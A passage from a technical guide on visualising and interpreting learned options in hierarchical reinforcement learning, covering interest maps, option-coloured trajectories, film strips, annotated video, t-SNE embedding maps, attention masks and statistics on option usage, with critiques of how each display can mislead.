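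Khetarpal and colleagues first drew interest maps for four options in four rooms, with brighter colours for higher interest. They fixed the controller to give every option the same probability, so only differences in interest decided the choice. Each option came to favour a different region, and most options also stopped in particular rooms. Ordinary option-critic, trained for comparison, produced options that stopped everywhere. The doorway pattern of 2016 evidently does not appear under all conditions, as the training here differed in using a fixed controller, a lower discount factor and only 500 episodes.

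Their second set of maps follows two options through a change of task. The agent is a point that starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, and there are two goals, each worth a reward of 1. After 150 rounds of training, the experimenters remove whichever goal the agent has visited more. The figure has three rows. One shows sampled paths, with red dots for option 0 and yellow dots for option 1, and the other two show the interest of each option across the maze. The columns show successive stages of training:

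- **At the start**, both interest maps are random.
- **At the end of the first task**, option 0 has high interest along the lower diagonal of the map, and option 1 favours a different region.
- **After the goal disappears**, both maps shift, and the two options eventually specialise in different regions again.

A label such as "the option for the lower diagonal" might therefore be accurate for one saved version of the network and wrong for a later one, so the caption should include the point in training when the map was made. The controller was also learning in this experiment, so the interest maps do not fully determine which option the agent would choose. The paths in the top row help because they show which options the agent used. Option-critic's options, by comparison, were active throughout the maze and had specialised less.

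An option can still start in the dark areas of these maps. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) points out that Khetarpal and colleagues allowed every option to start in every state. In a separate illustration, they let an option start only where its interest was at least a threshold k. A map with that threshold marked would show a true initiation set.

### How the number of arrows grows

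With one arrow per cell, drawing four options in the 104 cells of four rooms takes 416 arrows, and drawing eight takes 832. This is manageable with one panel per option. If the agent can face in four directions and its actions depend on the direction, four options need 1,664 arrows. Ten doors that may each be open or closed would multiply the original 416 arrows by 2¹⁰, giving 425,984, which would take almost five days to read at one second each.

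A single NetHack level has 21 × 79 = 1,659 map squares, so drawing four options would take up to 6,636 arrows for just one arrangement of monsters, objects and health. Checking the arrows also becomes harder. *When Do Options Help?* could check its arrows because four rooms is small enough to solve exactly. The paper notes that a large environment would need a substitute for the list of correct actions, and that the substitute might be wrong.

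In a continuous environment, which has no cells, an analyst can evaluate an option at regularly spaced points. This works in the T-shaped maze because the state consists of only two coordinates. In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, the state also includes the ball's two velocity components. Fifty values for each of the four quantities would give 6.25 million points per option. Fixing the velocity at zero reduces this to 2,500, but the map then covers only a ball at rest, and the option may behave differently when the ball is moving.

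If an agent has a recurrent network, listing every state of the environment is not enough to draw a whole option, because the arrow in a cell can also depend on the contents of the network's memory.

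## Drawing sampled trajectories coloured by option

When an environment has too many states to list, or when the agent's memory affects its choices, an analyst can still run the agent and draw the paths it took under each option. These paths show only a sample of the option's behaviour. The clearest early case is MODAC, an agent built by Veeriah and colleagues, who drew whole options in a gridworld but had to switch to sampled paths in DeepMind Lab.

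### How MODAC learns its options

MODAC trains on many tasks, with a new one picked at random for each episode. The controller learns from the task's reward. Each option has a reward function of its own, a neural network that assigns a number to every action in every state, and the option's policy learns to collect that reward. Another network supplies the termination function. Nobody writes the option rewards by hand. The agent learns them by alternating between two steps:

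1. The agent acts on some training tasks. Training adjusts the controller to earn more task reward, and adjusts each option's policy to earn more of that option's own reward.
2. The adjusted agent acts again, possibly on a different task. The algorithm calculates how a small change to an option's reward or termination function would have altered the policy that came out of step 1, and whether the altered policy would have earned more task reward. It then changes both functions in the direction that helps.

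If giving option 2 slightly more reward for moving towards a doorway would have produced a policy that did better on the tasks, the algorithm raises that reward. Researchers call the gradient it uses a meta-gradient, because calculating it requires differentiating through an earlier training update.

Each MODAC option therefore has its own objective, but that objective is encoded in a network's weights, so an analyst still needs pictures to find out what it is.

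Veeriah and colleagues use the example of a building in which every option leads to a doorway to justify letting the controller pick primitive actions. If the goal is in the middle of a room, no sequence of options ends there, but the agent can use options to move between doorways and then primitive actions to reach the goal.

### One redundant option among four

Veeriah and colleagues trained MODAC in a gridworld of four connected rooms, with goals in only three of them. MODAC learned four options, and the team drew each one as a panel of arrows. From any cell, three of the options led to the upper-left, upper-right and lower-right rooms respectively. The fourth led to one of two areas that other options already reached, depending on where it started. The team called it redundant and suggested that three options were enough because the goals occupied three rooms. Consistent with this, the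 controller often picked only three of the four options by the end of training.

The appendix describes the same experiment with other numbers of options. With two, one option led to the upper-left room and the other to the upper-right or lower-right room, depending on where the agent started. That second option behaves much like the redundant one, but it was the agent's only way to reach those rooms, so a viewer has to see the whole set before calling any option redundant. With eight options, five led to rooms with training goals, two moved left in similar ways, and one had no clear destination. The team suspects that the controller rarely chose those last three during training, which left them poorly defined.

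In DeepMind Lab, the agent sees the maze in first person, its recurrent network has memory, and the maze layout changes every episode. Veeriah and colleagues judged the state space too large to show an entire option in one plot. Even a complete set of arrows would have described the option in only one maze.

### Following the controller through an episode

The team ran the trained agent and drew its path on a top-down view of the maze, using debugging information that the agent never receives. Primitive actions are blue, and options have other, arbitrary colours. The path starts at a white circle and ends at a green one.

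One of Veeriah and colleagues' figures shows the controller's choices in four episodes, two in small training mazes and two in larger test mazes. In one training maze, the agent needs only two options to reach the goal once it comes into view. In one test maze, the agent starts in the centre and uses a longer sequence of options, mixed with primitive actions, to reach the goal in the top-left corner. They concluded that the controller relied on options to explore and often switched to primitive actions near the goal.

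This fits the team's reason for allowing primitive actions. In the training mazes, the pattern also appeared despite a penalty on each decision, which adds up over a run of one-step choices. However, the conclusion is based on looking at paths, which do not show why the switch happens. The options may be too coarse for a final approach, or they may tend to stop when the goal appears, so the controller has to choose again more often.

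### Starting two options from the same state

Another figure shows options running without the controller. Veeriah and colleagues ran two options in a training maze, using the same seed so that the maze and starting position were identical, then repeated this with the same options in a test maze. In this figure, the green circle marks where the option stopped. In the training maze, the two options explored very differently, and one went straight to the goal once it came into view. In the test maze, neither found the goal, but both covered a large part of the maze.

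Trajectories show how two options differ in behaviour only if both options start from the same state. In an episode run by the controller, option 1 might appear only in corridors and option 4 only in rooms because the controller starts them there.

Two runs of the same option can diverge even from the same state, because the option's policy is probabilistic. It's safer to draw about five runs of each option from that state and check that paths of different colours differ more than paths of the same colour. If the runs start mid-episode, the analyst must restore the network's memory as well as the simulator's state.

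The caption should also give the length of each run. MODAC's options in DeepMind Lab lasted 12 agent steps on average. At four frames per step and 60 frames per second, that is 0.8 seconds, which seems too short to explore much of a maze. The runs in the figure were probably either far longer than average or made up of the same option several times in a row.

The straight run to the goal is also ambiguous because the goal was in the top-left corner in every panel. The option may have learned to approach the goal marker or to head for that corner.

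In *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kilic, Drexel and colleagues (2026) draw trajectories from several starting states. Their method sorts short sequences of recorded actions into numbered skills by how each sequence changes the agent's position. As part of this, a network learns to predict where a skill will take the agent from a given state. Their figure marks five starting states in a maze and shows the predicted end points on one side and the agent's actual paths on the other. A viewer can see whether a skill moves the agent in the same direction everywhere or changes near a wall, and whether the agent ends up where the network predicted. Kilic and colleagues report that the agent usually ended up close to the predicted point.

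### Turning a log into a coloured path

To draw a path, the analyst needs the position before every action, the position after the last one, the active option, and the column that marks new controller decisions:

```
draw the maze from above
for t = 1 to T:
    if active[t] is a primitive action: colour = blue
    else: colour = palette[active[t]]
    a = pixel(position[t])
    b = pixel(position[t + 1])
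    if the agent did not teleport: draw a line from a to b in colour
    if decision[t] = Y and t > 1: draw a small tick at a
circle position[1] in white and position[T + 1] in green
```

Take an invented agent that can move one unit in any compass direction or turn on the spot to look around. Its log for one episode of 20 steps is below, with P for a primitive action:

```
Step      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20 end
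Active    2  2  2  2  2  2  2  2  2  P  P  4  4  4  4  4  4  P  P  P
Decision  Y  -  -  -  -  Y  -  -  -  Y  Y  Y  -  -  -  -  -  Y  Y  Y
x         1  2  3  4  5  6  6  6  6  6  6  5  4  3  2  2  2  2  2  2   1
y         1  1  1  1  1  1  2  3  4  5  5  5  5  5  5  6  7  8  9  9   9
```

With orange for option 2 and dark red for option 4, the log gives eight segments:

| Steps | Controller's choice | Path | On the map |
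|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Option 2 | (1, 1) to (6, 1) | Orange, 5 units |
| 6–9 | Option 2 again | (6, 1) to (6, 5) | Orange, 4 units |
| 10 | Turn | Stays at (6, 5) | No line |
| 11 | Move west | (6, 5) to (5, 5) | Blue, 1 unit |
| 12–17 | Option 4 | (5, 5) to (2, 8) | Dark red, 6 units |
| 18 | Move north | (2, 8) to (2, 9) | Blue, 1 unit |
| 19 | Turn | Stays at (2, 9) | No line |
| 20 | Move west | (2, 9) to (1, 9) | Blue, 1 unit |

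The eight decisions produce only four stretches of colour: orange, blue, dark red and blue. The tick at (6, 1) is the only sign that option 2 ran twice. The turns leave no line, although an analyst could mark them with dots.

Primitive actions account for five of the eight decisions and a quarter of the steps, but only 3 of the 18 units of path length, so a reader who judges by the amount of blue will underestimate how often the controller chose them.

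Drawing a line from each position to the next shows every move. A common shortcut is to split the log into segments and plot each segment's positions separately, but this omits primitive actions, because each has only one row and a line needs two points. In this example, every blue line would disappear, including the moves next to the goal, and the option segments would no longer join up.

### Colours, repeats and overlapping paths

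Plotting MODAC's trajectories takes six colours, one for each of its five options and one for primitive actions. Colour-vision deficiencies affect up to 8% of people in some groups. People with protanopia, for example, lack the cones that respond to long wavelengths and have trouble telling blue from purple. If blue marks primitive actions, they could mistake a purple option for a series of primitive actions. Petroff's *Accessible Color Sequences for Data Visualization* (2021) offers sequences of six, eight and ten colours that were checked against simulations of three kinds of colour blindness.

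Petroff also required the colours to differ in lightness, which helps in black-and-white prints. The sequences suit a white background, so an analyst drawing on a dark or textured picture of a maze should fade the picture first. The start and end circles should have colours that no option uses. If a figure has several panels, each option should keep its colour in all of them, and a key should give its number.

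The more colours a plot uses, the harder they are to tell apart. Petroff generated candidate palettes using a scale designed so that equal distances look equally different, and required a minimum distance of 20 between any two colours in a set of six, but only 16 in a set of ten. Kilic and colleagues colour maze paths by skill, and their agents have 16 skills in the simplest mazes and 32 in others. With that many skills, it is clearer to give each one its own panel, with that skill coloured and the rest of the path in grey.

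Another possibility is to mark the start of each segment with a different shape for each option. *Redundant is Not Redundant* (2026) scores colour-shape pairs by how well people can tell categories apart using them. Its tests used scatterplots, so the scores may apply better to markers than to lines.

Veeriah and colleagues don't describe any mark separating consecutive runs of the same option. Ticks between runs work well on short paths. On longer paths, the analyst can alternate between a lighter and a darker shade of the option's colour.

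An agent exploring a maze often retraces its steps, so the later line hides the earlier one. Shifting the return path a few pixels sideways keeps both colours intact. Transparency is a poor remedy when colour identifies the option, because a translucent red line over a blue one looks purple, which may be the colour of a third option. If the agent passes through the same corridor many times, it is better to divide the episode into several panels by time.

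### Which episodes to draw

Veeriah and colleagues show 14 episodes run by the controller in the paper and its appendix, half in training mazes and half in test mazes. The agent reaches the goal in all 14. They do not explain how they chose these episodes. Even in a random sample, 14 successes in a row would not rule out fairly frequent failures, because an agent that fails one time in ten would succeed in all 14 episodes 23% of the time, and one that fails one time in five would do so about 4% of the time.

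Kilic and colleagues state that their coloured paths are examples of successful runs. Some come from mazes in which the agent controls a simulated humanoid, where the best success rate any version of their method achieved was 53% and most versions did much worse. A typical humanoid episode is therefore a failure, but the figure includes none. Failures are worth drawing because they may show behaviour that successes cannot, such as a controller that keeps choosing the same skill while the agent is stuck against a wall.

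The simplest safeguard is to fix the rule for choosing episodes before looking at any paths. For example, the analyst could draw the episodes from the first ten evaluation seeds as small panels and put the number of successes in the caption. If there is room for only one large panel, the episode of median length is a reasonable choice.

Ten episodes from one trained agent show only how that agent behaves. *METRA* (2023), which presents a method for learning skills without task reward, includes paths from all eight of its training runs. Option numbers are arbitrary, so option 3 in one training run need not resemble option 3 in another, and giving them the same colour would suggest a link that doesn't exist.

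### Colouring by region or by target

In a trajectory plot, colour can also show where the agent is or where it is going. In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, Rangarajan and Rao (2026) colour the same path both ways. Their agent first explores at random and learns which other places it tends to reach from each place. An algorithm groups these places into regions, and the agent learns a policy for travelling from each region to each of its neighbours. These policies act as options, and a planner acts as the controller, choosing the next region to enter.

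In a U-shaped maze, the algorithm found four regions. One panel colours the path by the region the agent is in, and the other colours it by the region the agent is heading for, with gold for the final approach to the goal. If the regions are numbered 1 to 4 from start to goal, the colours along the path follow the order 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first panel and 2, 3, 4, gold in the second.

Colouring by current region adds little here, since the background already shows the regions in faint colours. Any path through the maze, even a random one, would have the same colours in the same places. Colouring by target shows which target the planner chose. In the U-shaped maze, each region has only one way to make progress, so the choice is predictable. In a room with three exits, though, two paths could cross the same floor on the way to different doors, and only the target colours would distinguish them.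 They would also show when the agent had strayed into a region it was not heading for.

Colouring trajectories by target region can give different options the same colour. The policies for going from region 1 to region 2 and from region 3 to region 2 are separate options, but they share a target and therefore a colour. Four regions in a row have six policies between neighbouring regions but only four targets.

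The gold stretch, like the blue near MODAC's goals, shows where the agent stops using options and finishes the trip with primitive actions. Rangarajan and Rao built this switch into their algorithm, whereas MODAC's controller learned it.

Colouring by current region is more useful when nothing else on the plot marks the boundaries. Rangarajan and Rao also apply their method to Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They plot the car's position against its velocity and colour each point by region. This plot has no walls, so the colours show where the learned boundaries fall. The velocity axis separates passes through the same position that would overlap on a map of position alone.

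MODAC has no list of target regions. An analyst could colour each segment by where it ended, but this would show the outcome rather than the aim. If the episode ended while an option was crossing a room, that room would look like the option's destination.

### Whether the agent can observe its position

Researchers who study skill discovery, the learning of reusable behaviours without a task reward, often plot paths in x–y coordinates with one colour per skill. *METRA* does so for several simulated robots. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends METRA to account for the environment's symmetries. It plots 48 randomly sampled skills, each run for a fixed number of steps. Every path therefore has a single colour, as in MODAC's comparison from a shared start, and no controller chooses between skills.

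Chang and colleagues found that their method's skills spread fairly evenly across the plane, while METRA often produced clusters of skills that differed only slightly in direction. Readers can't tell 48 colours apart, but they can see this overall pattern without identifying individual skills. Each skill here is a latent goal, and when that goal has two components, an analyst can set the hue by its angle so that similar skills have similar colours.

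The agents in these figures differ in what they can observe of their own position:

| Source | Agent | How it gets its position |
|---|---|---|
| Veeriah and colleagues | MODAC in DeepMind Lab | Must infer it from first-person images and memory |
| *METRA* | Four-legged and humanoid robots that see images | Can infer it from a floor whose colour varies from place to place |
| Chang and colleagues | Four-legged robot that sees images | Can infer it from a floor whose colour varies outwards from the centre |
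| Kilic and colleagues | Point and humanoid in mazes | Receives it directly |
| Rangarajan and Rao | Point in mazes | Receives it directly |

The maze paths that Kilic and colleagues colour by skill come from agents that are given their position. They also train a version for a four-legged robot that must work out its position from images. This is a middle case, because the robot gets no coordinates but the designers painted the floor so that an image would reveal its location.

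These differences affect how an analyst should word a label. If an agent receives its coordinates, its skill can depend on them, and the label "goes to the top-left corner" may describe what the policy responds to. A MODAC option in DeepMind Lab does not receive coordinates. If its path ends in the top-left corner, the option may be responding to a goal marker, a wall or an opening that happened to be visible along the way.

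## What to draw when there is no map

A robot arm fixed to a table stays where it is, and a line across a floor says little about how a one-legged robot keeps its balance. For agents like these, an analyst can show what the body or the camera image looked like while each option ran, or plot numbers from inside the agent. Four displays do this:

| Display | What goes in | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
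| Film strip | Rendered frames and the active option | A row of still pictures from one run |
| Annotated video | Every frame, the controller's decisions and the agent's own estimates | The run, with gauges beside it |
| Embedding map | A network's internal values at thousands of steps | A scatter of dots in which neighbours usually have similar internal values |
| Attention map | The weights by which each option scales its input | A shaded picture for each option |

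### Film strips

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Intrinsic Options* (Zhang, Yu and Xu, 2021) uses film strips to show the options of HIDIO, an agent whose controller picks a new option every three steps. Each option is a latent goal of four or eight numbers, depending on the task. During training, a second network predicts the option from the states and actions that followed it, and the lower level receives more reward when the prediction is accurate, whether or not the option has a purpose that a person could name.

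After training, the team sampled options from the controller, held each one fixed until the end of an episode and rendered the result. In KickBall, a wheeled robot must push a ball into a goal. One option drives forward and kicks the ball in, and three others turn right at different speeds and angles. One turn is so sharp that the robot falls over and cannot recover. In Pusher, a robot arm must push a puck to a target, and the options sweep the arm at different heights and with different joint positions.

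These strips show options running for much longer than they do in use. A KickBall episode can last 200 steps, in which the controller would normally make 67 decisions, about one every three steps. "Turns right" may describe three steps of an option well, but "kicks the ball into the goal" describes the result of choosing the same option many times in a row. The tumble may never occur in ordinary play because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, such short options let the controller switch before the current one does harm.

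A second strip, from an ordinary episode, is therefore worth adding, with a coloured border around each frame to show the active option. One colour is not enough if an agent blends several options at once. The frames should include every controller decision. A strip with one frame every 20 steps would skip six or seven HIDIO decisions at a time, but it would suit QDOS, whose controller picks a new skill every 20 steps. Anakewat, Osa and Harada (2026) tested QDOS on tasks including a simulated kitchen in *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*.

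Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, used frames to show where options end. In their example run of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, options end while the robot is in the air, just before it descends. They concluded that the two options work together to secure the robot's posture and balance, since a small mistake on landing can be catastrophic.

The training rule offers a more direct explanation. In each state, a bonus R measures how much the two options' action probabilities differ. Training adjusts the termination function β to increase the average of β × D, where

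D = (R − mean of R) ÷ standard deviation of R

Suppose the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. If R is 0.9 in the air, D is 2 and training raises β there. If R is 0.4 on the ground, D is −0.5 and training lowers β. The frames therefore show where the options differ most, which may not be where balance matters most.

D is also a relative measure. If every R were a hundred times smaller, D would be the same, so β could still peak in the air for two nearly identical options. Printing R under each frame would reveal this.

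Another of their strips is easier to interpret. In OneRoom, a first-person task in which the agent must find a red box, one option turns the agent on the spot until the box comes into view, and the other then moves the agent towards it. A viewer can tell these two motions apart without knowing how the options learned to stop.

### Annotated video

A film strip omits most of a run and doesn't show what the agent computed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues, 2023) comes with full videos that show the agent's internal estimates beside the picture. The agent, H2O2, plays the Hard Eight, a set of first-person 3D tasks that require exploration and offer few rewards.

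H2O2's controller sends the lower level either a primitive action or a latent goal of 32 numbers, each between −1 and 1. To train the lower level, the algorithm picks two moments from a recorded episode, encodes the camera image from the later one as a goal, and rewards the lower level for reaching it. In the main version of the agent, an option ends when a classifier indicates that the agent has reached the goal, or after seven steps.

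The video adds four things to the agent's view:

- **Red frames** mark the steps at which the controller makes a choice.
- **A bar plot** shows the 32 numbers of the current goal.
- **A curve** shows the estimated value of pursuing that goal. A flat line marks the threshold below which the agent treats a goal as unattainable and abandons it after one step.
- **A second plot** shows how likely the agent is to be zero steps from the goal, one step, two steps and so on.

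The last three are valid only while an option is running. Avila Pires and colleagues warn that points below the threshold line are a plotting artefact, because they belong to steps before the option started. For agents with an internal switching signal, a timeline of that signal could run below the picture in the same way.

The team inferred from the videos that options covered moving towards objects, picking them up and carrying them, while primitive actions seemed to reorient the agent's view. Most of the controller's choices were primitive actions, and goals typically lasted three to seven steps.

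An agent can choose primitive actions in most of its decisions and still spend most of its steps following options. For example, ten decisions might consist of seven primitive actions and three goals lasting five steps each, so options would account for 15 of the 22 steps. This example averages 2.2 steps per decision, and Avila Pires and colleagues report typical averages between 1.0 and 2.5 across versions of the agent.

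The plots also show the estimated value rising as the agent approaches its goal, and the predicted distance shifting towards zero. The option ends when the agent predicts that zero is the most likely distance, so ending at that point is not evidence that it succeeded. Both plots show the agent's own estimates, which could be wrong at the same time.

### Why the bars do not give the goal's meaning

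The bar plot shows exactly which goal the controller sent. A viewer can see when the goal changes, but not whether it means "pick up the apple", for several reasons:

- **No bar has a fixed meaning.** The encoder learned its own code. If someone reordered the 32 numbers and adjusted the networks to match, the agent would behave identically while every bar plot looked different.
- **Nothing turns the numbers back into an image.** Some encoders train together with a decoder that reconstructs the original picture, but H2O2's does not.
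- **The goal may not correspond to any real view.** The controller generates the 32 numbers itself, and Avila Pires and colleagues found that early in training it often asked for goals the agent could not attain.
- **The lower level may not respond to the goal.** Without an additional prediction task during training, it frequently ignored the goal altogether.

The team also found that H2O2 performed best when training pushed the encoded goals strongly towards a standard bell-curve distribution, whatever the image. This limits how much a goal can convey. To test whether the goals conveyed anything, the team built two versions in which the lower level received no goal and the controller decided only when to hand over control. These did worse than H2O2 on three of the six tasks where any agent made progress, and about as well on the other three, so the goals probably carry useful information.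 However, the goal-free versions also lacked the extra prediction tasks, which might explain some of the gap.

A designer could make the bars more informative by encoding a library of stored camera images and displaying the few whose codes are closest to the current goal. If those images all show an apple at close range, the viewer might guess that the goal is to get close to an apple.

Avila Pires and colleagues started instead from a goal they understood. They gave 100 copies of the lower level an image of a golden apple directly in front of the agent, then plotted their positions from above. The copies set off in a similar direction, but their paths diverged after about 40 steps. Some crossed a pit of cubes, and others spent a long time around a corner of the room. Each copy received the goal up to 20 times in a row, so these paths, like HIDIO's strips, show much more than a single use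 of an option.

Annotations are easier to read when people have defined the terms in them. Emunds and colleagues label still frames from Seaquest with the rules that hold and the skill that NEXUS selects. In one frame, an enemy is close and a diver is available, and the agent fights. In another, the diver is easier to reach, and the agent goes to rescue it. The caption gives the diver's closeness to the enemy as only a "likely" explanation for the first choice, because the agent made the final choice using learned estimates.

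### Embedding maps and how t-SNE makes them

A scatter plot can show 120,000 frames as dots, far too many frames for anyone to watch side by side. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) made such plots for a deep Q-network (DQN) playing Atari games. A DQN estimates the return from each primitive action and has no options, but the team wanted to know whether option-like behaviour had developed inside it.

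For each game state, they recorded the 512 values in the network's last hidden layer. They condensed these to 50 numbers and used an algorithm called t-SNE to place each state on a map. t-SNE works as follows:

1. It converts the distance d between two points in the original space into a similarity, roughly exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²). The scale σ is smaller where points are crowded.
2. It scatters the points on a plane, where similarity is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + d²).
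3. It moves the points little by little to bring the two sets of similarities closer together.

Close neighbours usually stay together, but larger distances are unreliable. Two points that lie 3σ and 6σ from a third have similarities to it of about 0.01 and 0.00000002. Both are nearly zero, so drawing the second point twice as far away barely improves the match. Since σ adapts to crowding, a tight cluster and a loose one can also take up similar areas on the map. The axes have no units, and a run from a different random start can move the clusters.

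Even the clusters may be misleading. Earlier theory showed that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters that exist in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that a t-SNE map does not reliably show how clustered the data are. In one example, the map has two clear clusters although all the original distances are nearly equal. In another, the map is a shapeless blob although the data split easily into two groups, apart from a single point placed deliberately to disrupt the map.

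Besides looking at the shape of the map, Zahavy and colleagues coloured its dots by features such as oxygen level or the number of missing bricks, and their tool showed the game image for any dot the user clicked. They also drew arrows between successive states. If a cluster had a clear entrance and exit, they called it an option.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, there are three clusters in which the agent digs a tunnel on the left side. Once the agent enters them, it does not leave until the tunnel is finished. It then moves to other clusters, in most of which it keeps the ball above the bricks. In Seaquest, the agent has an option for refilling oxygen. It can enter this option from two areas of the map, depending on how much oxygen it has when it picks up a diver, but it always leaves through the same cluster.

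The arrows are stronger evidence than the clusters because they come from the order of play. They show that digging has a consistent beginning and end, but not that the network contains a separate tunnel-digging behaviour, since a flat policy that responds to the same situations in the same way would produce the same arrows.

### The graph of clusters

Interpreting these maps by hand takes time and experience, so *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) automates part of the work. Its algorithm sorts the dots into 20 clusters, taking into account where the agent was just before and after each state. It then counts how often play moves from one cluster to another. The resulting graph has a node at the average position of each cluster, lines for the transitions, and an average game image beside each node.

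Of the many clusterings the algorithm tries, it keeps the one with the lowest entropy:

e = −Σᵢ |Cᵢ| Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

Here |Cᵢ| is the number of states in cluster i, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of moves from cluster i that lead to cluster j. With base-2 logarithms, a cluster with 90% of its moves leading to one cluster and 10% to another contributes 0.47 bits per state, while one with moves split evenly among four clusters contributes 2 bits per state.

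On the Breakout graph, cluster 10 has one main transition, and its average image clearly shows the ball carving the left tunnel. Clusters 6 and 16 lead to more clusters, and their average images are hard to make out. Ben Zrihem and colleagues therefore describe the skills in these two clusters as much less well defined.

The graph is easier to follow than 120,000 dots, but some of its neatness comes from the method. Choosing the clustering with the lowest entropy favours clean transitions. The algorithm also forms clusters from the two t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate, so any false gap on the map can become a boundary in the graph. The team found that values calculated from the graph correlated highly with the network's own, but this check is only partly independent because the network's values helped define the clusters.

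### Embedding maps in recent work

Researchers now often map latent goals or latent actions instead of game states. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) maps three kinds of vector recorded from a humanoid robot while it kicked, dribbled, moved and trapped a ball. One encodes general human-like motion, another adjusts the first to the task, and the third is the result. The researchers ran t-SNE once on all three kinds together and showed each kind in its own panel. Separate runs would have produced unrelated layouts. They compared only local neighbourhoods and did not interpret the axes.

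The four skills overlap in the panel for general motion and separate more clearly in the panel for task adjustments. Some of that separation is expected, because the adjustment depends on which skill the robot is performing. *CLAW* (2026) gives a better test because its model learns latent actions from pairs of consecutive images in Crafter, a survival game, without seeing the true action labels. The labels are used only to colour the map, so where the colours form coherent regions, the model must have learned that structure without the labels. The map is drawn with UMAP, a different projection method.

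*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) examines a language model's hidden states as it reasons. It compares five projection methods but uses them only for pictures, calculating every measurement from the original vectors. The same rule would help with options. For each dot, an analyst can find its ten nearest neighbours in the original space and count how many appear in the same cluster in the picture. If many do not, the cluster may be a product of the projection.

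Distances between latent goals can be misleading even in the original space. Anakewat and colleagues explain that when an agent learns skills from noisy recordings, different latent vectors can produce indistinguishable behaviour. Two distant dots may therefore represent the same skill, and the only way to tell would be to run the agent with each vector from the same state.

### Attention maps for each option

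*Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) gives every option a mask that multiplies each input by a number between 0 and 1. The option's policy, value estimate and termination function all receive the masked input, so a picture of the mask shows how much of each input reaches the option.

In the four-rooms environment, the input is a list with a 1 for the agent's cell and a 0 for every other cell. The mask has one number per cell and can be drawn as a heat map. In cells where the mask is close to 0, the option receives an almost blank input and can barely distinguish those cells from each other. In the published example, the four options attend to different regions, and each runs mostly in the region it attends to.

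This division comes partly from the training objective, which penalises masks that resemble one another and masks that change abruptly between neighbouring states on a path. Chunduru and Precup chose the strength of these penalties partly by judging how diverse the masks looked. Separate, smooth regions are therefore not evidence that the task divides naturally into four parts.

Low attention also does not rule an option out. The paper reports a probability of 0.17 that an option runs in a state where its attention is below 0.01. If that means the chance of a particular option running in such a state, it is not much lower than the 0.25 that a random choice among four options would give.

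For Atari games, Chunduru and Precup first applied the masks to 512 features that a network had extracted from the image. Each of two options used about 20% of them. A feature has no single location on the screen, so these masks cannot be laid over the game. They wrote that in Seaquest one option "appears to focus" on fish and divers near the middle, and the other on the oxygen bar and on objects entering at the edges. Their figure shows when each option was active, so readers cannot check this description against the masks.

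They then tried masks over pixels in Asterix, another Atari game. These masks can be drawn on the screen, and the two options specialised according to whether the player's character was in the upper or lower half. The method needed more tuning, with four penalty weights instead of two, and performed no better than ordinary option-critic. Training also used an automatic outline of the objects in each frame to discourage attention to the background, so when a mask picks out objects, this is partly because it was trained to.

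A dark pixel in such a mask can still affect the option, because the network that produces the mask sees the whole frame and a change in a dark area can alter the mask elsewhere. The bright pixels are available to the option, but some may have no influence on its actions.

Saliency maps mark the pixels that most affect a trained network's estimates, but even when a pixel does influence the agent, they don't show how. In one Seaquest frame, a map made by Zahavy and colleagues highlighted a diver that the agent was shooting at, apparently because it had mistaken the diver for an enemy. A reader could have taken the same highlight as a sign that the agent was about to attempt a rescue.

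## Counting how options are used

A film strip or coloured path shows only a few runs of an option, so it is a poor guide to how often the controller chose that option, how long it usually lasted, or whether another option did much the same thing. An analyst can calculate all of this from the log over hundreds of episodes and print the numbers beside the figure.

### Share of choices and share of time

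After training MODAC, Veeriah and colleagues froze its options, gave them to an untrained controller, and recorded what that controller chose while it learned unfamiliar tasks. In DeepMind Lab, it chose options 63.76% of the time and primitive actions 36.24% of the time. Options lasted about 12 steps on average and primitive actions last one, so a hundred choices would produce about 765 steps under options and 36 steps of primitive actions. Options therefore filled roughly 95% of the steps.

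In general, if p is the share of choices that go to options and L is their mean length in steps, then:

share of steps = pL ÷ (pL + 1 − p)

| Tasks | Share of choices (p) | Mean length (L) | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 56.11% | 5.46 | 87.5% |
| DeepMind Lab | 63.76% | about 12 | 95.5% |
| Four Atari games | 60.79% | 7 | 91.6% |

L has to be averaged over the controller's choices, not over the list of options. Suppose one option lasts 2 steps and another lasts 22. The plain average is 12 steps, but if the controller picks the short option nine times out of ten, the mean run lasts 4 steps. Using 4 for L would lower the DeepMind Lab share from 95% to 88%.

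The DeepMind Lab result also combines the option length from the training tasks with the share of choices from the test tasks. This matters little here, because even if options had lasted only half as long in the test tasks, they would still have filled 91% of the steps.

Options can fill most of an agent's steps even when the controller does not prefer them, because each option lasts several steps. The gridworld agent had four options. If it also had four moves, as is usual in a gridworld, a controller choosing at random would pick options half the time, and at 5.46 steps each they would fill 84.5% of the steps. The measured share was only slightly higher, at 87.5%, so it helps to report the share expected from random choice alongside the measured one.

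### How options degenerate

Options are degenerate if they stop after one step, never stop, or duplicate one another. As *The Option-Critic Architecture* acknowledges, maximising return tends to produce the one-step kind. The agent's network produces a number z and converts it into a termination probability, β = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Each visit to a state then changes z as follows:

change in z = −(learning rate) × β(1 − β) × A

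Here A is again the estimated return of continuing the current option minus that of choosing again. If the controller always picks the option with the highest estimate, A is never positive, so z can only stay the same or rise. The rise may be slow. If the learning rate multiplied by the size of A is 0.01, β takes about 1,300 visits to go from 0.5 to 0.9. Options may therefore be long early in training and much shorter later, so the counts and the figure should come from the same saved network.

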